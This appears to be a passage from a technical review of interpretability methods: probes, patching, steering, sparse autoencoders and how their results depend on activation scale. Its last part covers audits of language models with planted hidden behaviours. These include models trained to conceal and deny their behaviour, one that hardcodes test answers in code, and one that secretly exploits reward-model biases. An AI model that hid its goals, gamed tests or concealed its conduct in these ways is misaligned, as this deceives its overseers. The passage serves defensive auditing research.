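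This is strong evidence that the model relies on that attention link. The evidence that it doesn't use depth or distance is weaker, because copies of that information could have survived the ablation. Sharma and colleagues also found, using a different intervention, that these directions help determine where the model attends. The two main tests also aren't equivalent, since one deletes a concept's direction and the other cuts the connection through which the model retrieves the answer.

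### Effects that the intervention creates

As in experiments on brains, an intervention can exaggerate a concept's importance by producing activations that never occur normally. Strong steering is the most obvious case. In AxBench, stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching can have the same problem, even though it seems safer because it copies in a value that the model produced itself.

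Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit both varies with the input and affects the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but its value is always 0.

The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected first unit with the dormant second unit. Suppose we patch along it, with 1 as the original input and 5 as the other input. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their positions along this direction differ by 4/√2. The patch therefore adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect the same output from patching the third unit, but this patch left that unit unchanged. It changed the output by activating the second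 unit, by an amount that depended on the difference in the first unit's values.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The task was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the answer is "Mary". The model uses the order of the two names to find the answer. The researchers searched one layer's hidden units for a direction along which patching would reverse the order and make the model prefer "John".

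Patching along the direction the researchers found removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. But at least three quarters of the dimensions in those hidden units are disconnected from the output, and when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching all the hidden units at once had an effect of −8%, meaning it slightly strengthened the preference. The researchers also found a direction in the main activations, which collect the output of every layer so far. Patching along that direction had an effect of 141%, enough to reverse the preference on average, and removing the disconnected part only reduced this to 128%.

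Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the third unit of the three-unit network. With inputs of 1 and 5, patching that unit gives 5, but patching only its connected part gives 1.8, so the test would reject the one unit that carries the input to the output.

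That calculation depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define patching with a direction of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect, which answers the objection. But the network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same connected part, and the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test. The example is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

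Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that a patch can halve a preference without changing behaviour, for instance when the preference was already tiny. But GPT-2 normally favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log-odds, reduces the odds to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change even though the answer stays the same.

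The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. Wu and colleagues are right that a disconnected part doesn't by itself make a direction misleading. The strongest evidence in the GPT-2 case comes from patching the whole layer. If replacing all of a layer's hidden units doesn't move the answer towards "John", then the layer's normal variation doesn't determine which name the model chooses, and the effect of patching one direction within it comes largely from an unnatural combination of values. Researchers who report the effect of a direction can check for this by also patching the whole component that contains it.

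### When in training a concept becomes causal

Readability and causal effect may also develop at different times. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight points in training. At each point, Xun trained probes to predict a target variable on four kinds of simple task, then steered along each probe's direction and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer.

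The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the first checkpoint tested, at step 1,000. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect the answer. In the largest model, the AUROC of the output rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the right answer made it less likely. The only significant improvement came in the largest model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000.

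These results fit the view that information becomes readable before a model learns to use it, but they don't show readability turning into causal influence, because that influence rarely appeared. With 48 comparisons at this threshold, chance would produce about two significant results, so the five that Xun found are only modest evidence of real effects. Xun had set rules in advance for testing when the effects begin. Under those rules, the tests were inconclusive, and a replication on two OLMo-2 models counted as "weak".

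Two features of the design also make it hard to tell whether the models were using the variable. Xun steered only along the probe's direction, which Sadeghi and Becker found to be a poor choice for truthfulness. Steering along the mean difference might have worked where the probe's direction failed. Xun also didn't compare the models with an untrained network, so the study can't show how much of the early readability was due to training.

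Xun also measured how much the activations varied along the probe's direction. In the largest model, this variation grew 57-fold during training, while the effect of a push of length 1 remained tiny. Xun describes the effect as less than 0.11% of the variation, but the two have different units, so the percentage has no clear meaning. Because of this growth, a push of length 1 went from about 26 times the typical variation at the first checkpoint to less than half of it at the last, so the same intervention tested an extreme change early in training and an ordinary one at the end.

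## One small network on which the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement between measures of prominence comes from differences in the scale of activations. A network whose activation has only three numbers is enough to show this.

Suppose the network computes three concepts, a, b and c. Each is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest, independently of the other two. The activation is

h = (3a, 0.3b + ε, c)

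where ε is noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first output is 2 times the first number, or 6a. The second output is 20 times the second number, or 6b plus some noise. Neither output uses the third number.

| Measure | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | 100% | 99.87% | 100% |
| Found by a dictionary of two directions | yes | no | yes |
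| Output change when the value is swapped | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Output change per unit of length | 2 | 20 | 0 |

The three numbers have variances of 9, 0.1 and 1, totaling 10.1. The concepts account for 9, 0.09 and 1 of these. The best probe for b fails only when the noise pushes the second number across zero, which takes noise of more than three standard deviations. A dictionary with only two directions best rebuilds the activation by keeping the first and third numbers, which captures 99.0% of the variance but loses b completely.

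Swapping a concept means changing its value from +1 to −1, or the reverse, without changing the other concepts. Swapping a moves the activation by 6 and swapping b moves it by only 0.6, but each swap changes the matching output by 12.

Therefore c ranks well above b on variance explained, although c affects nothing and b controls an output. Swapping the values gives a and b equal scores, while a push of fixed length gives b a score ten times as high as a's. Probe accuracy is nearly the same for all three.

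### A change of scale that leaves the outputs alone

Multiplying the second number by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10, from 20 to 2, leaves both outputs the same for every input. But a and b now explain 45% of the variance each, and c explains 5%. The two-direction dictionary now keeps b and loses c. A push of length 1 along b's direction changes the output by 2 instead of 20. Only the probe accuracies and the effects of swapping don't change.

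If we multiply by 100 instead, b explains 89.1% of the variance and a explains 0.9%, the reverse of the original figures. We can change c's share even more easily, because we don't have to adjust any output weight.

Burns and colleagues made this point, writing that variance is "not an intrinsic quantity to a network's behavior". Engineers also rescale activations this way in working models. In *SmoothQuant* (2022), Xiao, Lin and colleagues wanted to store activations as 8-bit integers, but a few channels (positions in the activation) held values about 100 times larger than most others. They divided each channel by a suitable factor and multiplied the matching weights by the same factor, with negligible loss of accuracy in models of up to 530 billion parameters. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) still uses this method to prepare models for 4-bit storage. The variance explained at such a layer could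 differ before and after the change, although the two versions are mathematically the same model.

Stretching is one example of an invertible linear map, which is any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and shearing. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that if two networks always give the same probabilities, and their last-layer activations and output weights use every dimension, then an invertible linear map turns one network's last-layer activations into the other's. The small network doesn't meet these conditions because its outputs don't depend on c, so its outputs constrain its activations even less.

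### Which results depend on the coordinates

The table below shows which results stay the same when we transform the activations and adjust the later weights to compensate. Rotation and uniform rescaling are invertible linear maps, so a result that stays the same under every invertible linear map also stays the same under those two, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains. Kornblith and colleagues give the entries for CKA and CCA, and the others follow from the definitions.

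| Measure | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | yes | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| Recovery by a TopK SAE | yes | yes | no |
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | yes | yes | yes |
| Effect of swapping the value | yes | yes | yes |
| Effect per unit of length | yes | ranking only | no |
| Effect at a fixed side effect | yes | yes | yes |
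| Effect of ablation | yes | yes | no |

The entry for SAEs assumes that training finds the best solution. The entry for probes assumes no penalty on large weights, because a penalty would make faint concepts harder to read. The two steering entries assume that researchers push along the concept's mean difference.

Ablation fails the last test because it depends on which directions are perpendicular. Suppose we add the third number of the original activation to the first, giving (3a + c, 0.3b + ε, c), and make the first output 2 times the first number minus 2 times the third. That output is still 6a, and the mean difference for a still lies along the first number. Ablating this direction set the first output to 0 in the original network, but here it leaves −2c, so the output seems to depend on the concept c even though 6a does not.

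Rescaling also changes probe weights and steering directions in opposite ways. When we multiplied the second number by 10, b's mean difference grew tenfold, while the weight a probe needs to give the same score shrank tenfold. The angle between a probe and a mean difference therefore depends on the coordinates. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about angles in general, and it applies to any test that matches a latent to a concept by their cosine. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that probe weights and steering directions look interchangeable because researchers store both as lists of the same length.

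Whitening the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction, would stop variance explained from depending on how we scaled the concepts in the small network, but it would also turn the measure into another probe score. Each concept's share would be the R² of the best linear prediction of the concept from the activation, divided by the number of dimensions. This gives 33.3% each for a and c, and 30% for b. The whitened measure therefore doesn't measure how much of the original activity a concept accounts for, and it gives the unused concept c as large a share as a.

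### Whether trained networks have a natural scale

The rescaling argument shows that the outputs alone don't determine a concept's variance. There is evidence that architecture, noise and training each favor some scales over others in real networks, but this doesn't make variance a reliable measure of how much a network uses the concept.

Architecture matters because most language models repeatedly normalize the residual stream, the running total of their layers' outputs. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each number by a learned gain. If the small network applied RMSNorm before computing its outputs, multiplying b's number by 10 would lengthen the whole activation and, ignoring noise, shrink the first output by about 27%.

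Rotation causes no such problem. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that rotating the residual stream can give an equivalent model. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) adds that the gains must first be absorbed into the neighboring weights. Otherwise, the only rotations and reflections that leave a typical RMSNorm model equivalent are those that reorder the numbers, flip their signs, or both. Sweeney made random changes of this kind to seven models, and their output scores changed by at most 0.00013. GPT-2's normalization doesn't allow sign flips, and making them changed its output scores by about 106.

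This favors measures that change under stretching but not under rotation, such as variance explained and CKA. However, normalization constrains faint concepts the least, and the measures disagree most about those concepts. Doubling b's number would shrink the first output by only 1.3%. In a larger activation, a concept that accounts for 0.01% of the squared length could grow tenfold while lengthening the activation by only 0.5%.

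The constraint also depends on where researchers record the activations. After a normalization layer, they can rescale each channel freely without changing the outputs by adjusting its gain and the next layer's weights, as SmoothQuant usually does. In the hidden layer of a ReLU network, where each unit replaces negative values with 0, they can scale up a single unit and scale down its outgoing weights to match, but most rotations would change the outputs.

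The effect of noise depends on where it enters. In the small network, the noise in b's number grows along with b, so rescaling doesn't make b any easier to read. Rounding error enters later and doesn't grow with b. If we stored the original activation in 4-bit integers with one step size for all three numbers, b's number would round to 0 for about 20% of inputs. Xiao and colleagues found that rounding a 66-billion-parameter model's activations to 8-bit integers with a single step size cut average accuracy on four tasks from 69.5% to 33.1%. Giving each channel its own step size kept accuracy at 69.4%, so the model evidently relied on information in channels with small values.

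Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed that minimizing the effect of noise in the weights determines the representation in a two-layer linear network, up to rotation. With suitably scaled noise, the expected increase in error grows with the sum of the squared activations and the squared output weights, and all networks that minimize this sum have the same representation up to rotation. Minimizing the effect of noise in the inputs doesn't determine the representation, because that effect depends only on the function that the two layers compute together.

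In the small network, the average squared length of the activation plus the squared output weights is 414 before the tenfold rescaling and 28 after it. If we ignore ε, the sum is smallest when a and b both have a scale of about 2.45 and c disappears. SmoothQuant's default setting, which makes each channel's largest activation equal to its largest weight, would also give a and b this scale. In a network that fully minimized sensitivity to weight noise, a and b would each explain half the variance and c none, so variance would be a good guide to how much the network uses each one.

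Braun and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to recognize handwritten digits. They could rearrange one network's activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image. In a separate test, they altered networks in ways that left their outputs unchanged, such as rescaling units or adding unused ones. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights, but this doesn't show that ordinary training always finds the most robust representation.

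Training does seem to push variance towards directions to which the loss (the error that training reduces) is sensitive. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that noisy training updates enlarge activations along these directions, while weight decay shrinks them in every direction. When the two effects balance, the covariance of the activations should be proportional to that of the gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each activation. The paper scores this match by correlating the entries of the two covariance matrices. If the small network's two outputs had independent errors of equal size, the network would score −0.12 before the tenfold rescaling and 0.995 after it.

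In an image network, the score near the output passed 0.7 early in training and continued to rise. The match was also well above a random baseline in a transformer with 100 million parameters. From the third layer on, activation variance was roughly proportional to gradient variance. In the first layer, it grew with the cube of gradient variance, so a direction with ten times the gradient variance of another would have about a thousand times the activation variance. More weight decay consistently improved the match in simpler networks.

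These results support using variance as a rough guide, especially in later layers. But Ziyin and colleagues subtracted the average from their activations and scaled each to the same length, because the match was strongest that way. They suggest that rare outliers may otherwise disturb it. Raw activations can behave differently, as they did in Quemy's tests of GPT-2. Lampinen and colleagues also found their tenfold gap in variance between easy and hard concepts after ordinary training.

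Training settings may also change the scale. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) argues that training can select one universal representation from many equivalent ones, but not when weight decay determines the selection. A difference in a concept's variance between two models could therefore come from their training settings.

Scale matters more clearly for what a network learns next. Kornblith and colleagues note that gradient descent in a linear model converges first along the directions of highest variance. If we reset the small network's two output weights to zero and retrained them, the weight for a would approach its target about 90 times as fast as the weight for b. After the tenfold rescaling, both weights would approach their targets at nearly the same rate. Variance can therefore help predict which concepts the network will learn first in further training, even when it is a poor measure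 of what the network uses now.

### What to check when two measures disagree

High variance with no effect on the output suggests that later layers don't use the concept, as they don't use c. But the network may have used a second copy of the concept in place of the one the researchers changed, or the concept may affect only outputs they didn't record. To check both, they should replace the layer's whole activation with one from an input that differs only in this concept, and compare all the output probabilities on varied texts. If nothing changes, they can add a correlated concept to the regression to test whether it accounts for the variance.

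High probe accuracy with no matching latent suggests that the concept is faint or rare, like b, or that the SAE has divided it among several latents. For example, a dictionary with eight latents, one for each combination of a, b and c, could rebuild 99.9% of the small network's variance with no latent for any single concept. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction can show whether it still contains the information. If it doesn't, researchers can retrain the SAE on inputs where the dominant concepts don't vary. In the small network, keeping concept a fixed removes 9 of the 10.1 units of variance, and the retrained two-direction dictionary then includes a direction for b.

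When a probe is accurate but changing the concept has no effect, the probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept, or the researchers may have steered in the wrong direction. They should repeat the steering with the mean difference instead of the probe's weights, and compare the probe's accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network.

A large effect from a low-variance direction has two common explanations. Later weights may amplify a concept's small signal, as they do for b, or an oversized push may have activated a direction that is normally inactive. Researchers can tell these apart by limiting the push to values that occur on real inputs. If the effect remains, the network probably uses the concept, and PCA and reconstruction scores are not reliable ways to find others like it.

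Sometimes a latent changes the output in the expected way, but a probe for the concept in its description does poorly. The description is then the first thing to doubt. For example, someone who looked only at a latent's strongest examples might think it represents law when it represents formal writing. Testing the latent on new labelled texts, including formal texts about other subjects, would show which concept it responds to.

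## What audits of models with planted behaviours show

The checks above start from a known concept, but an auditor has to find the behaviour first. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's hidden behaviours, so nobody can say how well the search went. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model, which they call a model organism, and count how often an auditor who doesn't know what they planted can identify it.

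The auditors in early tests were people. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. But people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so recent studies mostly use AI agents, which are language models that question the target model, use tools and draw conclusions over many steps.

### Fifty-six models with one hidden behaviour each

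Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, appear only in particular situations.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker version of this training gave the model evasive answers to imitate, and the stronger version also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. The 14 behaviours, two ways of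 planting them and two ways of hiding them made 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each tool, or 896 per tool. This scoring is generous because the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses and can succeed by listing common chatbot faults.

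| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering in a conversation. Writing the user's turn means the target produces the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. The helper model wrote many varied prompts for these tools. Without it, the three tools did no better than chat alone.

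The study tested five white-box tools, which use the model's activations: SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the logit lens. Activation oracles answer questions about activations in words. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which words score highest. For models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with these tools. For models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training, it was about 34% with or without the tools. With the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

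The tools differed widely around the average of 46.9%. Steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chat alone on these models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report little benefit from SAEs or the logit lens on any type of model, so most of the gain came from activation oracles and steering towards confessing.

How researchers planted the behaviour often mattered more than which tool the auditor used. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 83–87% of audits of models trained on documents, which is unsurprising because the tool uses raw text similar to those documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone.

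### When evidence doesn't lead to the right guess

The SAE tool ran the target on 50 general questions, listed the most active latents at each token, and then discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. The tool helped most clearly with a model whose planted behaviour was scepticism of laws regulating AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool, where latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy.

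This is evidence that an SAE can point an auditor in the right direction, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose the example because a tool made a difference. Activation oracles did better on the same model (14 of 16), and so did two of the prompting tools (15 of 16 each). A gain of seven audits out of 16 on one behaviour would alone raise the average over 14 behaviours by about 3 percentage points. Since the SAE's average benefit was small, it can't have helped much with the other 13 behaviours on average.

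In another case the SAE produced relevant evidence, but the agents still failed. The target had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the code contained ready-made answers.

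Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between the evidence a tool provides and the agent's success. The gap also occurs with black-box tools such as Petri. Petri's summaries directly described one model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agents mistook this for sycophancy.

Agents also failed to use helpful tools, and never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it without a helper. Other tools distracted them. Agents using chat alone found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but those with Petri's summaries found it in only 37, because they pursued Petri's suggestions instead. The summaries did help agents find deference to users who are wrong, which they found in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. Steering towards honesty often made the target admit to faults it didn't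 have, which the agents then investigated.

AuditBench's success rates therefore measure a tool and an agent together. If a tool scores poorly, its output may contain no evidence of the behaviour, or the agent may have ignored or misread the evidence. A more capable agent might do better with the same output.

### The same behaviour can be easier or harder to read

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how Minder and colleagues studied the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on data about a single subject. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences. Steering with an amplified version of this average was often enough to reveal the behaviour.

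Averaging over many texts removes the changes specific to each text and keeps the changes they share. The method works because narrow training leaves a trace of its subject that is present even when the model processes unrelated text. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training weakened this trace, even with one unrelated example for every ten about the behaviour. A plausible reason is that the unrelated data trains the model to keep the new subject out of its ordinary answers.

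Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects what auditors can read from a model. They trained 61 versions of two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each to have one of three harmless behaviours: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model on example conversations, documents, or pairs of responses from which it learned to prefer one (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). They used each kind of data with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which made six methods. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeated a stage of OLMo's original training with the behaviour worked into less than 2.5% of the examples, which is closer to how a real model might learn an unwanted behaviour.

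The researchers adjusted the training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. The rate was roughly 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75–80% for submarines. Matching the rates lets us compare how readable a behaviour is across these models without the result depending on how often they show it.

The table covers the OLMo models with the submarine behaviour. The last column gives the probability that the logit lens assigns to words related to the behaviour when applied to the average activation difference at the last layer.

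| Training method | How often the model shows the behaviour | Probability on relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The most readable model shows the behaviour slightly less often than the least readable, but its score is 20 times as high. It was trained on about 1,000 conversations, all on military topics. The integrated model was trained on about 385,000 examples, of which 1.8% concerned the behaviour.

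Activation oracles gave a similar result. An agent that read only the oracle's descriptions identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but 10.8% of the time for integrated DPO. The researchers also used the trained models as teachers, training a fresh model of the other type on each teacher's responses. The agent identified the behaviour in these students 16.3% of the time on average, with 5.6% for students of DPO teachers and 28.9% for students of teachers trained on conversations. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the teachers may be easy to read partly because their training data had an unnatural style, which the students never see.

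These differences are unlikely to come from chance in training, because training the cake models on the same data in a different order barely changed their scores. But the ranking of training methods often changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model. Models trained with integrated DPO were usually among the hardest to read, though not for Italian food with the logit lens.

Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide a behaviour either. Across eight comparisons using oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' findings, even though this study used ten times as much unrelated data relative to the behaviour data. One difference is that Szablewski and colleagues trained the mixed and unmixed models until both showed the behaviour equally often. If mixed data weakens a behaviour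 as well as its trace, researchers who don't make this adjustment could mistake one effect for the other.

The high scores also depend on having the original model for comparison. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the submarine models' own activations at the same layer, relevant words received no more than about 0.001% of the probability. The comparison requires a version of the model from before it learned the behaviour, and for many models no such version is available.

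The SAE results depended most on the choice of text. On general prompts, only one of twelve Gemma models produced more relevant latents than the researchers expected from noise, and it did so narrowly. On prompts about military topics that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models did. An auditor could have found the behaviour this way if they already suspected something military, but probably not otherwise. The study used one ready-made SAE with about 16,000 latents, so a larger one, or one trained on other text, might work better.

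All these models have about a billion parameters, and their planted behaviours are harmless. Models that show a behaviour equally often, such as mentioning submarines, could also differ in how far the concept moves their activations. In the three-number network of the previous section, two concepts had equal effects on the outputs although one moved the activation ten times as far as the other.

### Predicting decisions instead of naming a behaviour

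An agent that succeeds with a white-box tool might have succeeded simply by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test that controls for this. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named facts, called fields. Each model follows its own randomly generated rule, which uses one to four fields.

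A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on fields the rule doesn't use, and the rest learned no explanations. The agent saw ten decisions and, in most conditions, one tool's output for the same ten cases. One language model wrote a rule based on this information, and another applied that rule to 90 new cases. The score is the share of the target's decisions that this rule predicted.

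| Information given to the agent | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the target's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and RelP scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Decisions and SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

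A gradient measures how fast the target's preference for "yes" over "no" changes as the numbers that represent a field change slightly. RelP, short for relevance patching, is another gradient-based method. When the target gave no explanation or a false one, these two methods improved predictions by about 3 to 5 points. SAEs and the logit lens made no clear difference. When the explanation was truthful, reading it worked best.

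Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the advantage of plain gradients is less certain than that of RelP. But every method used the same models and the same ten decisions, so the comparison is more precise than those margins suggest. RelP's advantage grew to about 10 points when the methods had only three decisions to learn from.

Accuracy also understates how much the gradient-based methods reveal. Zhong and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well the fields in the agent's rule matched the right ones. For rules with four fields, RelP raised this score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Such a rule contains 15 tests, so an agent can identify all four fields and still get many decisions wrong.

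Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in natural units, that the tool's output adds about the target's decision on a new case, beyond the ten decisions, the explanation and the case itself. If the tool adds no information, the gain is zero. The result assumes an agent that makes perfect use of everything it receives, so extra information never hurts it. A real agent can do worse with extra information, as happened with steering towards honesty in AuditBench, so a tool can lower the audit score even if its output contains useful evidence.

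### What each tool's scores depend on

To find out why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores the tools give to individual fields. They used the 80 models that decide whether to buy a car and the five fields with only two possible values each. For gradients and RelP, a field's score is the sum of the values the method assigns to its tokens. For the logit lens, it is the average score the lens gives to the field's name. For SAEs, it is the total activity of latents whose descriptions mention the field.

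The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores they could predict from which field was scored, how much more they could predict by adding the field's value, and how much more by adding whether the model's rule uses the field. This is the variance explained in the tool's scores, not in the activations.

| Tool | Which field it is | Its value (added) | Whether the rule uses it (added) |
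|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, plain activity | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, activity weighted by rarity | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, latents chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Each model has its own random decision rule, so a field such as a car's color affects the decision in some models and not in others. A useful tool gives color a high score in the first group and a low score in the second, and RelP largely does this. The logit lens gives color much the same score in both groups, because its score depends mainly on which field is being scored.

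The last column is probably not low just because the researchers added rule membership after the other facts. The rules are random, so which field a score belongs to is almost unrelated to whether the rule uses that field. Even if an auditor subtracted each field's average score, rule membership would explain only about 4% of the remaining variation in the logit lens scores, compared with about 57% for RelP.

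Scores for the gradient-chosen SAE latents hardly depend on the field's identity, but they hardly depend on the rule either, so almost all of their variation comes from something else. Zhong and colleagues conclude that SAE latents don't divide up the gradient well, but there are other possible explanations. The scores count only latents whose descriptions mention a field, so they could miss a relevant latent that was poorly described. The public SAEs were also made for the original Gemma models, so they may have had no latents for what fine-tuning added.

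All ten fields appear in the target's input, so finding a field in the activations is weak evidence that the field affects the decision. The agent has to learn which fields affect the decision, and a gradient estimates that directly. Pando is therefore a favourable test for gradients. It lists every candidate concept in advance and provides decisions to explain, while an auditor of a real model may have neither a list of concepts nor decisions to explain.

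Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent search for better methods, trying 78 variants over about 25 hours. The best one predicted decisions only 1 to 2 points more accurately than RelP, and the agent didn't find a new kind of evidence.

### Tools that describe activations in words

An SAE's latents need descriptions before an auditor can use them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary of latents with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the target. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error, as it does for an SAE, but this does not reward descriptions for being true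 or readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text before each activation, then limited how much later training could change the descriptions. The finished NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

One audit tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Researchers had trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The study listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

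An audit succeeded only if the agent established that the target's odd habits, such as the chocolate, came from its knowledge of errors in reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of audits. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

SAE latents pointed to individual habits, including the chocolate one, but not to the idea of exploiting a reward model. NLA descriptions sometimes identified a habit as a known reward-model bias, which helped agents connect the habit to its cause, a step at which AuditBench's agents often failed. NLAs didn't help agents find significantly more habits.

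The comparison with SAEs isn't entirely even. An NLA starts as a copy of the target, so its weights already contain what the target learned from the invented documents. When an NLA's description names the Oxford study, the name may come from those weights, with the activation serving only as a cue. An auditor may not mind, since the clue is correct either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence about what the activation represents. The researchers also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though they applied the new rule to every tool.

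The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through described individual habits but not the motive behind them. Without the earlier work, an auditor would have had to try several layers.

When agents had access to training data, their results depended heavily on how they searched it. Agents given only the collection that contained the invented documents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and NLAs did not help further. Agents that were also given data from later training stages did worse because they searched mainly in that data.

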